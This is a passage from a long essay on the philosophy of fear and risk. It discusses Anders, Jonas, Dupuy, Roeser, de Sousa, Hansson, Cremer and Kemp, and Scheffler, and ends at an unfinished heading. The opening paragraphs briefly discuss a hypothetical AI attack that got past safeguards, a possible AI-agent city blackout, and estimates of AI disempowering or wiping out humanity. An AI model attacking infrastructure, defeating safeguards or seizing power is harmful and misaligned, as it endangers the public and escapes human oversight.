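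Many warnings also accompanied the attack. The Straits Times reports that by the time of the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of Americans had followed the news that AI companies themselves wanted a slowdown. Someone who became more worried in September may have been reacting to the attack, to the news about the companies, or to a friend who had heard about both.

It isn't much easier to tell whether experts changed their minds over the summer. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, said in September that there was a more than 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade, but he might have said the same in June. Answers from a panel of experts to the same question before and after the attack would be better evidence.

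The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI agreed that AI development needed pacing, and OpenAI said in August that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. OpenAI's engineers certainly had new evidence, because they had learned that particular safeguards didn't hold. But a company might also pause because of regulators, customers or lawsuits, even if nobody there thought extinction was more likely than before.

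Even a perfect poll of how worried people were before and after July couldn't separate new evidence from old expectations that had become vivid. Suppose Lena and Omar both put the risk of catastrophe at 10% in June, and both say 48% in September. They had expected different things:

| | Lena | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Chance, in June, of an attack like this within a year | 80% | 5% |
| Right credence in catastrophe if it happened | 12% | 48% |
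| Right credence in catastrophe if it didn't | 2% | 8% |
| Average, which is the credence in June | 10% | 10% |

Omar was astonished by the attack, and his 48% follows from his earlier beliefs. Lena had expected something like it, so she should have gone up to only 12%, not 48%. She may have a good reason for the extra 36 points, such as a detail of the attack that surprised her. Otherwise she is reacting to something she already knew, as Carlsmith did with his simulated village. A pollster who asked only how worried they were would get the same answer from both.

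Lena could learn more about her own reactions by writing down, before the next incident, how likely she thinks it is that AI agents will black out a city within two years, and what her credence in catastrophe would be the morning after. If the blackout happens and her credence is far higher than she predicted, she can ask herself what she has learned that she didn't expect.

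## Fear as a source of knowledge

Agata and her sister Rosa live in a village on the side of a volcano. Lava has reached the village once in the past 400 years, so geologists put the annual chance at 1 in 400. Both sisters accept the figure, but only Agata is afraid of the mountain.

Some philosophers ask whether Agata knows something that Rosa doesn't. They think people can learn through fear and other emotions what is valuable and in danger. If so, a risk assessment that leaves those emotions out is incomplete, even if everyone in the village acts sensibly on the estimated probability.

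Whether fear can be a source of knowledge depends on what fear is. *'The harvest of despair'* (Ware and Whittington 2020), a study of fear and risk around Mount Etna in Sicily, compares three theories. Suppose the smell of smoke wakes you and you leap out of bed with your heart pounding. According to the first theory, your fear is simply your awareness of what your body is doing. According to the second, your fear is a perception that the fire is dangerous, much like seeing that it is orange. According to the third, your fear includes a judgment that the fire threatens something you care about.

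Ware and Whittington prefer the third theory, on which fear can be reasonable or unreasonable, as a belief can. But Rosa could make the same judgment calmly. The second theory gives Agata a better claim to special knowledge. A driver with normal vision sees that a traffic light is red, while a colour-blind driver works it out from which lamp is lit. Similarly, Agata might perceive a danger that Rosa has to work out. But both drivers know they have to stop, so even on this theory the sisters may know the same fact in different ways.

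### Anders and the limits of imagination

Günther Anders, a German Jewish philosopher who fled the Nazis in 1933, spent much of his later life campaigning against nuclear weapons. He set out his main argument in *Reflections on the H Bomb* (1956). It goes roughly like this:

1. People can now destroy the whole of humanity.
2. Imagination and feeling have limits. A person can repent one murder, but not a million.
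3. Such feelings normally hold people back from killing, so the restraint is weakest when the killing is greatest.
4. People who can't imagine or feel what a weapon would do don't really understand it.
5. So nobody understands the hydrogen bomb, including the people in charge of it, and everyone has to try to stretch their imagination until their fear matches the danger.

Anders called the mismatch between what people can make and what they can imagine the "Promethean gap". Dawsey (2026), in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, lists other versions, such as the gap between what people know and what weighs on their conscience. In 1959 Anders wrote a set of theses for students in Berlin, which a Mexican journal has republished as *Tesis para la Era Atómica*. In them he borrowed the idea of a subliminal stimulus from psychology, meaning one too weak to cause a reaction, and called a deed too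 big to cause one "supraliminal".

The experiments on psychic numbing later gave his second premise some support, but his third is less secure. In the trolley thought experiment, most people say they would flip a switch to divert a runaway trolley from five people to one, but wouldn't push a large man off a bridge to stop it. One person dies in both cases, so the difference can't come from the number of dead. It seems to come from how directly the killer is involved. Bombing a city may therefore be easy because the crew are far away and only press a button, and they might feel just as little if the bomb killed one farmer. Anders did think that distance and the division of labour dull people's consciences, but he also believed that the size of the deed has its own effect, which the trolley case doesn't support.

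The fourth premise is about knowledge. In *Commandments in the Atomic Age* (1957), Anders argued that people fail to grasp how everyone dying differs from one person dying. Others remain to remember a person who dies, but if everyone dies, nobody will remember anything, and it will be as though the past had never happened. Someone who thinks of nuclear war as a very large number of deaths has missed this. But a reader can understand the point from those few sentences without feeling afraid, just as a one-line reminder about lost future generations changed many people's answers in the survey on extinction.

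The instruction to feel an "amount of fear that corresponds to the magnitude" of the danger also has a problem, because people can follow it only if they already know the magnitude. Anders says their fear is far too small, so they have to learn the magnitude from physicists and from counts of warheads instead. His argument therefore makes fear something people ought to feel about a danger they have already learned of by other means.

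He also distrusted experts. He thought that generals and politicians were no better than anyone else at imagining the end of the world, and so had no right to tell ordinary people not to be afraid. This argument is convincing about what extinction would mean, which no profession has learned from experience, but much less convincing about how likely a nuclear war is. An engineer who has worked on early-warning radar knows more than a philosopher about how often it gives false alarms.

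*Welcome to the Anderscene* (The Brooklyn Rail, 2024) quotes Anders's advice to "frighten thy neighbor as thyself". In the theses, he said this fear shouldn't include any fear of being called a coward, should send people into the streets rather than under the bed, and should be fear for everyone, including future generations. These conditions rule out panic and selfishness, but a person could meet all of them and still fear a danger that doesn't exist.

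In *Ten theses on Chernobyl*, written after the 1986 accident, Anders argued that the real danger was now the invisibility of the danger. He wanted people to learn to understand it as if it were in front of them, and to feel the fear this implies. Radiation is a good example of an invisible danger, but people near Chernobyl could not locate it through fear and needed a Geiger counter to do so.

### Jonas and the duty to be afraid

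Hans Jonas, another German Jewish philosopher who emigrated, wanted to know what people owe to generations who don't exist yet. He called his method the heuristics of fear, a heuristic being an aid to discovery. Jonas, in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979, argued as follows:

1. People recognize what they value most easily when something threatens it.
2. Modern technology threatens things that nobody has lost before, so nobody can learn their value from past losses.
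3. People therefore have a duty to imagine the distant harm that technology might do.
4. That harm would fall on strangers, so imagining it may leave people cold. They have a second duty, to summon up a feeling that suits what they have imagined.
5. Predictions about the distant future are uncertain. When humanity's existence is at stake, people should give more weight to the bad prediction than to the good one.

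Earlier philosophers mostly thought that fear gets in the way of thinking. *Methodological and Ontological Foundations of Fear Heuristics in H. Jonas’s Ethics* (2020) contrasts this tradition with Jonas, who wanted fear to help form people's values.

Jonas's first premise, that fear can show people what they value, matches experience. A woman may never think about her grandmother's dialect until she hears that only forty people still speak it, and her alarm then shows her that she cares. But it doesn't show that the dialect is worth saving. American slaveholders were terrified of abolition, and their fear clearly revealed what they valued. Distinguishing the two cases requires a theory of what deserves protection. Jonas's theory was that living things have purposes and that a world with purposes is better than one without them. He argued for it separately, and it doesn't depend on anyone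 being afraid.

Jonas's second duty, to feel fear for future people, is strange because people don't usually think of fear as something they can owe. He contrasted it with the fear of violent death, which arises without effort when someone sees a knife. Fear for people who will live in 2300 has to be deliberate. Jonas, like Anders, therefore needed to know how much fear was appropriate before feeling it.

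He also considered whether stopping an ecological disaster might take a tyranny, or even a noble lie, and critics have accused him of authoritarianism. One defender thinks he meant these passages themselves to be frightening, so that people would change willingly before anyone forced them to. Whatever he intended, a noble lie would make fear useless as a method of discovery, because people who are afraid only because their government deceived them have learned nothing about the climate.

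### When the bad prediction should win

Jonas gave several reasons for his fifth premise. He argued that there are many more ways to miss a target than to hit it. Evolution proceeds in tiny steps, so most of its mistakes stay small, while technology advances in huge steps that leave little time to correct mistakes. And although people may gamble with what belongs to them, nobody has the right to gamble with the existence of humanity, even for a wonderful future. Scholars often credit him with laying the groundwork for the precautionary principle, the idea that people should hold back from an activity that might do serious harm, even without proof that it will.

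Sunstein's main objection to the precautionary principle is that there are usually dangers on every side. Avoiding nuclear power, for example, can mean burning more coal, as it did after Three Mile Island. If the mere possibility of serious harm is enough to forbid something, the principle forbids nuclear power, coal, and having no electricity. He thinks people don't notice this because they are afraid of one danger and aren't thinking about the others.

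Sunstein prefers cost-benefit analysis. Officials list the effects of each option, including those that frighten nobody, estimate how likely each effect is, put a value on it where they can, and compare the totals. He argues that a list makes it harder to forget the people whom coal smoke will kill, but he doesn't claim that the totals settle every question.

Caribbean volcanoes are a good test. In 1902 Mount Pelée on Martinique killed about 28,000 people, most of whom could have left in time. In 1976 La Soufrière on nearby Guadeloupe began to shake and throw out steam and ash. Scientists quarrelled in public about what would happen next, and the authorities evacuated about 70,000 people. They stayed away for months, and the big eruption never came. Evacuees lost wages and their children missed school because officials had believed the bad prediction.

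Jonas could say that the officials were still right, since people can recover from lost wages but not from deaths like those in Martinique. But a cost-benefit analysis might well have supported the same decision. If there was a 5% chance of an eruption that would have killed 28,000 people, staying meant 1,400 expected deaths, which lost wages and schooling probably wouldn't outweigh. If the chance was one in a million, staying meant 0.03 expected deaths, and the evacuation was a bad idea. The rule about bad predictions doesn't distinguish between these cases, which officials must do when deciding whether to evacuate.

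Jonas's best defence is that he meant his rule for gambles with the whole of humanity, not for cases like Guadeloupe, and most of Sunstein's examples involve smaller stakes. This answers much of the objection, but not all of it. The philosopher Ronald de Sousa gives the example of nanotechnology. One person might say that nobody should develop it because it could bring unknown dangers, and another could reply that somebody must because it might bring unknown benefits that protect people from even worse dangers. If either choice might end in extinction, people have to ask which is more likely to do so. Sunstein accepts special caution about catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability, so he and Jonas disagree less about those than their general principles suggest.

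### Dupuy and the fixed future

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy starts from a memory of Henri Bergson's. For years before 1914, Bergson had thought a war with Germany was both probable and impossible. When it broke out, he was amazed at how easily something so enormous had become real. Dupuy thinks people now treat nuclear war and environmental disaster the same way. They know these things could happen, but they don't believe it.

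In a 2002 book, Jean-Pierre Dupuy argued that information can't make people believe in a coming catastrophe, because they already have the information. They see the catastrophe as one possibility among many, and a mere possibility is easy to put aside. He wanted them to think of it instead as a fixed part of the future, as real as something that has already happened, and then do everything they can to prevent it. He calls this enlightened doomsaying.

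Dupuy likes to retell a story by Anders about Noah, who is tired of warning people about the flood. One day Noah dresses in sackcloth and ashes, which people wore only when a close relative had died. A crowd gathers and asks who is dead. He answers that they are, and that they died tomorrow. After the flood nobody will be left to mourn them, so he is mourning them now. That evening a carpenter comes to his door and offers to help build the ark, so that the story will turn out to be false.

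The difficulty is that the carpenter's work can be useful only if the flood is not fixed. It helps to ask what forecast Noah could make that would still be correct after everyone had heard it. In an invented example, the risk of catastrophe is 40% if people expect to be safe, and 1% if they are certain of disaster and work as hard as they can to prevent it. Between these extremes, the risk falls in a straight line as the forecast gets worse.

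| Forecast that people hear and believe | Actual risk after they react |
|---|---|
| 0% | 40% |
| 29% | 29% |
| 100% | 1% |

The only forecast that stays accurate once Noah announces it is 29%, which leaves a 29% chance that everyone drowns. If he says 100%, he is badly wrong, but almost everyone lives. In this example the false prophecy is much better than the true one, at least until people find out and stop listening to him.

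Dupuy knows about the contradiction, and his solution is to keep the catastrophe in the future as something an accident could still cause. People should hold an image of the future that is frightening and believable enough to make them prevent it, "barring an accident". He thinks nuclear deterrence has worked this way, because leaders on both sides feared that a war might start without anyone choosing it. In the example, the accident is the remaining 1%. But people who think clearly about a 1% risk won't work as hard to prevent disaster as people who are certain of it, so the risk will rise again. His method works only if people react to the 1% as though it were 100%, which is probability neglect.

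In *The Heuristics of Fear*, Jonas hoped that people would believe his warnings and take precautions that made them untrue. He wanted to be the reverse of Cassandra, who in Greek myth made true prophecies that nobody believed. *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, in the Claremont Review of Books, quotes his remark that it would be very unjust to mock alarmists afterwards because things hadn't turned out so badly.

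It would be unfair to dismiss a warning that prevented a disaster, but afterwards such a warning looks the same as one that was wrong from the start. In the late 1990s, programmers warned that computers would fail when the date changed to 2000. Companies and governments spent heavily on repairs, and very little went wrong. The repairs may have prevented the failures. However, Italy and some other countries did much less and also had few problems, perhaps because they used software that had been fixed elsewhere, or perhaps because much of the danger was imaginary. To find out, someone has to study the machines that nobody repaired, since remembering how frightened people were in 1999 doesn't help answer the question.

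Noah could avoid the puzzle by saying that everyone will drown unless they build an ark, which stays true even if they build one. Dupuy worries that people will hear the "unless" as permission to relax. He may be right, but that is a claim about what gets people to act. His method fails as an account of knowledge, because nobody can know something that isn't true. If the carpenter believes that the flood will kill everyone, and his work prevents those deaths, then he never knew that everyone would die.

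### What indignation notices

Sabine Roeser, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, argues that whether a risk is acceptable is a moral question, which a probability and a number of deaths can't settle. People notice many of a technology's morally important features through emotions such as indignation, sympathy and guilt, and somebody without these emotions would miss those features. So risk assessors who dismiss the public's emotions as noise discard moral knowledge. Her case is better because it isn't mainly about fear and doesn't concern how likely a disaster is.

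An account of the 1669 eruption of Etna illustrates her point. As lava flowed towards the city of Catania, a group of its citizens covered themselves in wet cowhides, went up the mountain and broke open the side of the lava channel with iron bars. The lava turned towards the town of Paternò, and several hundred angry men from there drove the Catanians off. Someone who only counted houses would have supported the Catanians, since Catania was much bigger, but the men from Paternò noticed that other people were putting them in danger without asking them.

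Roeser thinks people can notice a loss of dignity in the same way. After a dam breaks, for example, an official might offer a poor family half the compensation he offers a rich one because his tables value lives by income. The poor family's first reaction would be to feel insulted, and the insult would be real even if the official had applied his tables perfectly.

But indignation feels much the same when it is mistaken. The men of Paternò would probably have been just as furious if Catania had asked politely, or if the lava had turned towards them by itself and Catania had refused to help turn it back. Roeser accepts that emotions can mislead people, and she wants people to test one emotion against another. A man who is angry about a wind farm near his house, for example, also has to sympathize with the families living beside the coal plant. She warns against both the technocratic mistake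 of ignoring the public's emotions and the populist mistake of treating them as the end of the discussion.

Researchers studied six patients with damage to a part of the brain that is necessary for normal social emotions. In dilemmas like the one with the man on the bridge, the patients were unusually willing to harm one person to save several. Roeser's supporters can say that the patients had lost the ability to see that something is wrong, while a utilitarian, who thinks that the right action is the one with the best total result, can say that the patients had lost a prejudice. The experiment doesn't settle this disagreement, because it shows only that emotions affect moral judgments, which both sides already believed.

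De Sousa answered arguments of this kind in a 2010 volume that Roeser edited. He agrees that people can't do without emotions, since he doubts that anything would have value for creatures who felt nothing. This applies to cost-benefit analysis too, because an official who puts a monetary value on a forest relies on somebody caring about forests. But he thinks people should be extremely suspicious of their emotions, especially about technology, because those emotions evolved long before technologies such as nuclear reactors existed.

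He points out that over the five years from September 2001, Americans were more than 200 times as likely to die from guns, road accidents or medical errors as from terrorism. He also says that after the attacks of 11 September, so many people drove because they were afraid to fly that the extra road deaths almost equalled the number killed in the attacks. That is probably too high, as Gigerenzer estimated about 1,600 extra deaths, a little over half the number killed in the attacks.

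De Sousa's objection can be stated in terms of expected loss. Fear might reasonably affect a person's estimate of either the probability or the size of a loss, but he thinks it often distorts both. If Agata's house is worth $200,000, a 1 in 400 chance of losing it each year is an expected loss of $500 a year. Suppose that on a bad night the danger seems twice as likely to her and the loss twice as great. Her estimate of the expected loss is then $2,000 a year, four times as much, although nothing about the mountain has changed.

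He divides a decision into three stages: people discover what the facts are and what they care about, justify a conclusion, and then act. Emotions belong in the first stage, because what people notice is evidence of what matters to them, and in the last, because nobody acts without caring. In the middle stage, he wants only explicit arguments and good statistics. For example, many people in Europe feel that genetically modified food is wrong because it is unnatural. In the middle stage, somebody can point out that smallpox is also natural and hardly anyone wants it back. The opponents then have to say what really bothers them, which might be that companies own the seeds.

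This seems a fair account of the men of Paternò. Their anger is a good reason to ask whether anyone has wronged them, but answering that question requires an argument about who may turn lava towards whom. Once somebody has learned to ask the question, a calm lawyer with a checklist can ask it too. Roeser could reply that the question would never have got onto the checklist if nobody had been angry, and de Sousa's first stage allows for that.

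De Sousa's middle stage isn't as free of emotion as he would like. He says himself that people accept even a simple logical inference because it feels right. He also thinks that some questions have no answer apart from how people feel. Epicurus argued that it is irrational to fear death because the dead feel nothing. De Sousa finds this consoling, but the poet Philip Larkin wrote that feeling nothing was exactly what he feared, and no further fact about death would show which of them was right.

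### What Agata knows

Agata might know about near misses, which the figure of 1 in 400 leaves out. Perhaps lava came down the valley nine times in those 400 years, and eight times it stopped just above the houses. Ware and Whittington compare this to a road where drivers often swerve at the last second but seldom crash. They think such a road is clearly dangerous, and that people can see this by imagining how easily the drivers could have crashed, without calculating a probability.

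They go too far when they say that probabilities can't take account of near misses. Suppose a geologist studies the slopes and concludes that lava that gets that far down has a one in three chance of reaching the houses. Nine such flows in 400 years would then destroy the village three times on average. The risk is 1 in 133 a year, three times the figure that came from counting disasters. Agata may have paid attention to the evidence the old figure left out because she was afraid, but anyone who looks at the old lava above the village can see it.

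She might also know that the mountain has changed. A rate based on 400 years doesn't change when the wells start to smell of sulphur. Burton makes a similar complaint in *Thinking with Whitehead about Existential Risk*. He thinks Bostrom's way of classifying catastrophes and estimating their probabilities encourages people to see a catastrophe as a single event that either happens or doesn't, and to overlook the process that leads up to it. He also worries that it neglects intuition and feeling, which people have acquired through long experience. That is a reasonable point about Agata's sense of the mountain, if her family has watched it for generations, but nobody has long experience of extinction.

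Fear can also make people worse at noticing things. In experiments that Ware and Whittington describe, frightened people were slower to spot targets at the edge of a screen and judged bad events to be more likely. They also discuss an earthquake that struck Catalonia in May 1448 and killed many people, partly because it came in the middle of the night and many buildings were already in bad repair. Someone who judged the danger of earthquakes by the fear that followed would have learned more about the condition of the buildings than about earthquakes.

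People who live near a volcano aren't always afraid of it. In 2003, researchers surveyed Trecastagni, a village 18 kilometres from the summit of Etna, three months after an eruption whose ash cloud was visible from space. When asked for their main worries about the village, residents mentioned the lack of social life more than twice as often as the volcano. This might be psychic numbing, or it might be good sense, since residents already live with the lack of social life and the volcano is unlikely to destroy the village.

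People can keep a rare disaster in mind in other ways. After a huge flood on the Danube in 1501, people along the river began to mark how high the water had reached. One inscription, in Linz, describes a marsh bird that sat on the rooftops during the flood. Rosa could learn from a mark like that on the village church wall without ever being afraid.

The rate certainly doesn't measure what the village is worth. Agata lies awake thinking about the bakery and the old men who play cards outside it, who would have to move to flats in different towns. Her fear has made her notice that she would miss the card players more than her house. The geologists didn't know this, and an official who priced the buildings wouldn't have learned it. Rosa may not have thought of it either, but she will probably agree as soon as her sister tells her.

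Agata also knows what it is like to live there and be afraid. She sleeps badly, and she has decided not to have her children's bedroom on the uphill side of the house. The volcano is already harming her, even though it may not erupt this year. Rosa doesn't suffer this harm, and it doesn't appear in any record of past eruptions, so an official who wants to count it has to ask Agata.

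## Danger understood through relationships

Agata would miss the old men outside the bakery more than her house, and no forecast of the lava's path includes that loss. Relational critics think something similar is true of danger in general. They make three claims, which are easier to tell apart in the case of the boy whose school is next to a plant.

The plant's owners exposed the boy to the fumes without asking his family, so his 10% chance of lung damage is a wrong as well as a misfortune. The families on his street know which shifts smell worst and which children cough afterwards, though nobody has measured these things. If the fumes drive people away, the street will lose its choir, and neighbours will stop minding one another's children. A count of damaged lungs would not include these losses. A person can accept one of these claims and reject the others. For example, a lawyer might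 be sure that the owners wronged the boy and still trust a chemist more than the neighbours about the fumes.

### An asteroid and a company

Suppose astronomers find an asteroid with a 1% chance of hitting the Earth and killing everyone, and a company announces a product that also has a 1% chance of killing everyone. With eight billion people alive, each carries an expected loss of 80 million lives.

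Engineers often use "risk" to mean an expected loss of this kind, one of several technical meanings listed by Hansson (2004) in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*. By that measure, the asteroid and the product are equally bad. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia entry, describes this way of judging as strictly impersonal. People enter the calculation only as holders of gains and losses, so a large enough gain to one person can always justify a loss to another. The calculation also leaves out the fact that the company chose to put everyone in danger.

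Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher, doesn't think a cleverer way of weighing outcomes by their probabilities will solve the problem. Hansson (2003), in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, starts instead from a right not to be exposed to risk, which holds unless there is a good enough reason to override it. It can't be absolute, because almost everything people do puts somebody else at some risk. A man who drives to the shops might hit a pedestrian, and an absolute right would keep him at home. (Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis.)

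Hansson argues that people may expose someone to a risk if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving can pass this test because the pedestrian may one day need an ambulance. The company fails it if its shareholders keep the profits from a risk that everyone bears.

The company might pass if the product did enough good. Suppose it would add five years to the life of everyone who survives. A woman with 40 years left would lose 0.4 expected years (1% of 40) and gain 4.95 (99% of 5), so she might well accept. But it's hard to say what the company owes to people who don't exist yet. They can't agree to the risk, and if the product kills everyone, they will never be born, so none of them will exist to have had their rights violated. A right not to be exposed to risk therefore protects the living much more clearly than it protects future generations.

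Consent is also a problem among the living. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, points out that societal risks, such as those from a liquefied gas plant, tend to be involuntary, while people have more choice about risks such as eating fatty food. Extinction is the extreme case, because someone who refuses to buy a product that causes it dies with those who bought it. If 60% of the world voted to allow the product, the other 3.2 billion people would still face the risk. Requiring everyone's consent would be worse. If a rocket would cut the total risk from the asteroid from 1% to 0.3%, counting the chance that the rocket itself causes an impact, one person's objection could leave everybody with the 1% risk.

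Someone who prefers to count lives has a strong reply. Suppose a government can remove either the 1% risk from the asteroid or a 0.9% risk from the company, at the same cost. If it chooses the company because the company is to blame, it leaves people with an extra 0.1% chance of extinction, or 8 million expected deaths. Dying because of an asteroid is no better for those people than dying because of a company.

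That seems right to me as an argument about how a government should spend its money, but it leaves out what the company should do.

The company can remove its risk by not selling the product, and the public shouldn't have to pay it to stop. So who has to act and who has to pay depends on the relationship, even though the two dangers are equally large.

The relationship can also affect the estimate. The company has a reason to publish a low figure, while nobody profits from understating the danger of an asteroid. If half of all such companies understate the risk by a factor of three and the rest report it accurately, a published 1% implies an expected risk of 2%, since 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 3% = 2%.

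### Knowledge that a community keeps

On 26 December 2004, an earthquake off Sumatra caused a tsunami that reached the nearby island of Simeulue within minutes. A tsunami had killed many islanders in 1907, and their descendants still told the story, with the instruction to run for the hills if the sea drew back after a strong earthquake. Nearly everyone ran, and only seven of about 78,000 people died. On the mainland coast of Aceh, where few people knew such a story, more than 100,000 died.

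The islanders had no official warning and no probability estimate. Any geologist could have put what they knew into one sentence, but the knowledge worked because people had grown up with it and didn't stop to discuss it. It also depended on somebody having survived in 1907, and an extinction would leave nobody to pass on the memory.

Experts form communities too, and the way they talk can make some things hard for them to think about. In *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals*, Cohn (1987) describes a year she spent among American nuclear strategists. She had come in 1984 for a summer workshop for college teachers. She found most of the strategists likeable and decent, and wanted to know how such men could calmly plan nuclear wars.

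The defense intellectuals Cohn studied called dead civilians "collateral damage" and bombs with less fallout "clean". They did not use the word "peace", and anyone who said it sounded like an activist. Their nearest term was "strategic stability", meaning a balance of weapons. When Cohn asked well-informed questions in ordinary English, the men treated her as ignorant, so she learned their vocabulary. She enjoyed using it, became less afraid of nuclear war, and could discuss the weapons for days without thinking of the people they would kill.

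She thought that replacing "collateral damage" with "mass murder" wouldn't be enough, because the strategists' calculations were about weapons. She quotes the argument that if each missile carries a single warhead, a country that strikes first ends up worse off, because destroying one missile in its silo takes about two warheads. If each side has 2,000 missiles and one side fires 1,000 to destroy 500, the attacker has 1,000 left and the victim has 1,500. By this count the attacker has lost, even though a thousand nuclear explosions have devastated the victim's country and the attacker's is untouched.

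Cohn also noticed that because the strategists couldn't know what the Soviet Union intended, they planned for everything it was able to do. She thought they eventually came to believe that it intended to do those things. This habit matters for anyone who writes scenarios.

Cohn's study is a careful account by one observer of one centre, and it can't show that different words would have led to different decisions. Larkin (2025), in *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals Revisited*, still treats it as an open question whether sanitized language makes leaders more willing to use nuclear weapons. Larkin read Cohn as a student and later became a nuclear scholar. She says she has caught herself getting impatient with outsiders who recoil from the jargon, but also that people in her field probably need some distance to work. They still have feelings about the subject, though. The closest thing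 to a fistfight she has seen among nuclear professionals was over civilian deaths in a "limited" nuclear war.

Numbers could also have helped Cohn's side, since she cites official American estimates that a "surgically clean" attack on missile silos would kill between 2 million and 50 million people. Those figures discredit the phrase as well as a photograph could. The strategists mistakenly counted missiles instead of people. Estimates of extinction do count people, but Cohn's question of what an expert's calculation is about is still worth asking about those estimates.

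### Who decides what counts as a catastrophe

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that much of the field is measuring the loss of a particular future. They call its most influential set of ideas the techno-utopian approach and find three beliefs in it. Transhumanism is the belief that it would be good to explore ways of living beyond the human, for instance as cyborgs or digital minds. Total utilitarianism is the belief that people should maximize total well-being, so a larger number of happy people is better. Strong longtermism is the belief that, at least in some situations, people ought to choose what they expect to be best for the very distant future. Cremer and Kemp don't claim that every writer in the field accepts all three.

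These beliefs can dominate a calculation. One of the lower estimates cited is that 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a billion would then save 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁹, or 10 million, expected lives. By this calculation, that would be better than saving a million people alive today for certain.

The beliefs also affect what counts as a catastrophe. Under Bostrom's definition, which includes the permanent loss of humanity's potential, a billion years of fair and sustainable life on Earth without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would put such a future in the same class as extinction in a nuclear war. A defender can answer that two things in the same class needn't be equally bad, just as theft and murder are both crimes. But a single probability of "existential catastrophe" combines the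 probabilities of both futures, so a reader can't tell how much each contributes.

Carlsmith's estimate shows how much a value judgment can matter. His sixth premise is that humanity's permanent loss of power would be an existential catastrophe. If he had agreed with the superforecasters about that premise, without changing his views about AI, his estimate would have fallen from 5% to about 2%.

Cremer and Kemp argue that too few kinds of people make these judgments. They cite a survey in which under a quarter of philosophers identified as consequentialists, the broad family that includes utilitarians. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90% were men. In the first version of their argument, Cremer and Kemp (2021) also listed some of the field's funding, including $10 million from Elon Musk to start one institute and a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy to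 start another. They accept that an unpopular moral view may be correct, but argue that it's dangerous to rely on one when nobody can be sure. They want researchers to separate the study of how humanity might die out from the question of which futures would be good.

One reply from inside the field is that people with much more ordinary values would make nearly the same choices. Someone might want eight billion unmodified humans to go on living on Earth for 100,000 years, and give each future person 1% of the weight of a living one. If people live for 80 years, that is 1,250 generations, or 10 trillion lives. At 1% each, they count as much as 100 billion living people, more than twelve times the number alive today. This person might not mind if nobody ever became a cyborg, but would still think preventing extinction mattered enormously.

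The same critic found it unclear what democratizing the field would involve, since hardly anyone wants random citizens to do the research. A sensible division of labor would let the public help decide which outcomes are worth avoiding and leave estimating the probabilities to people who know the subject. Even then, only people alive now could vote, and most participants in the survey about extinction didn't take future generations into account until the researchers mentioned them.

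The complaint about definitions is the hardest to dismiss. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves (2023), an Oxford philosopher, says that it isn't completely clear what "existential catastrophe" means, and compares several possible definitions. She has defended strong longtermism, so the complaint doesn't come only from outsiders.

### How groups choose what to fear

In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that every society faces more dangers than it can attend to, so it has to choose among them. They thought this choice helps people defend their way of living together. The Lele, a people in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, suffered from many tropical diseases but worried mainly about lightning, infertility and bronchitis, which they blamed on particular kinds of wrongdoing.

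Douglas and Wildavsky applied the same idea to Americans. People in hierarchies fear disorder, and people who live by the market fear whatever disrupts trade. Small voluntary groups struggle to keep members, so they emphasize huge, hidden and irreversible dangers that come from a corrupt outside world. Douglas and Wildavsky had environmental groups in mind. A critic could say much the same of the first people to worry about AI, who formed a small voluntary community around a huge danger that outsiders couldn't see.

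That might explain why those people noticed AI before others did, but it can't show that they were wrong. Douglas and Wildavsky themselves said that the dangers people select are real. The theory also predicted little when the psychologist Lennart Sjöberg tested it on survey data. People's cultural outlook explained only a small share of the differences in how they rated risks, often a tenth or less.

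The sociologist Deborah Lupton has a related objection to the affect heuristic, the habit of judging a risk by a quick good or bad feeling. In 2013 she argued that Slovic and other psychologists treat emotion as something that happens inside a person's head and distorts her judgment. Lupton thinks feelings about risk come from people's interactions with each other and with the places and things around them. For example, a pregnant woman might drink a glass of wine alone without much worry, yet feel sick with guilt drinking one at a dinner where everyone is watching her, even though her beliefs about alcohol haven't changed.

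Lupton's account is hard to test, because she says these feelings keep changing with the situation. But a finding from Slovic's own group supports part of it. In a survey published in 1994, white men rated many hazards as less risky than other Americans did. Most of the difference came from about 30% of the white men, who rated the risks as very low. This group also trusted experts more and was less willing to let ordinary citizens decide. The researchers suggested that white men see less danger because they control and profit from more of it. If so, the ratings partly measured people's relationship to those in charge of the hazard.

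This argument differs from Roeser's, since a feeling can come from someone's social position without revealing anything true. The trusting men may have underestimated the risks, or the others may have overestimated them. An analyst would need accident records to find out.

### What people would lose if nobody died early

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks readers of *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) to imagine that they will live a normal life, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after they die. He thinks most people would be horrified and would lose interest in much of what they do now. A cancer researcher whose work might produce results in 50 years would see little reason to continue it. Scheffler suspects many people who write novels or study history would lose interest too, although they could finish their work in time.

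To test whether people would despair only because the asteroid kills their children, Scheffler also considers a world, borrowed from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which everyone becomes infertile but nobody dies early, so no one loses a child. He thinks people would still despair. He concludes that what people value now depends on strangers being born later, in some ways more than on their own survival.

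On this view, the loss is relational. A historian sees her work as part of something that others began and others will continue, and if nobody continues it, her own work changes. A death toll can't include this loss, because in a world where everyone is infertile, nobody has been killed.

Scheffler's conclusion rests on a guess about how people would react. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt replied that people would still enjoy music and friendship even if humanity had no future. Susan Wolf, also a philosopher, thought they might find meaning in looking after one another. She also asked why the end of humanity should ruin people's work if it comes soon, when everyone already knows it will come eventually. Scheffler accepts that people aren't troubled by a distant end and finds this puzzling. In the survey on extinction, people were more likely to see the end of humanity as a special loss when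 it came through infertility than when a catastrophe killed everyone. This suggests that people see that loss when deaths don't distract them, but it doesn't show that they would stop working.

### When a way of life ends

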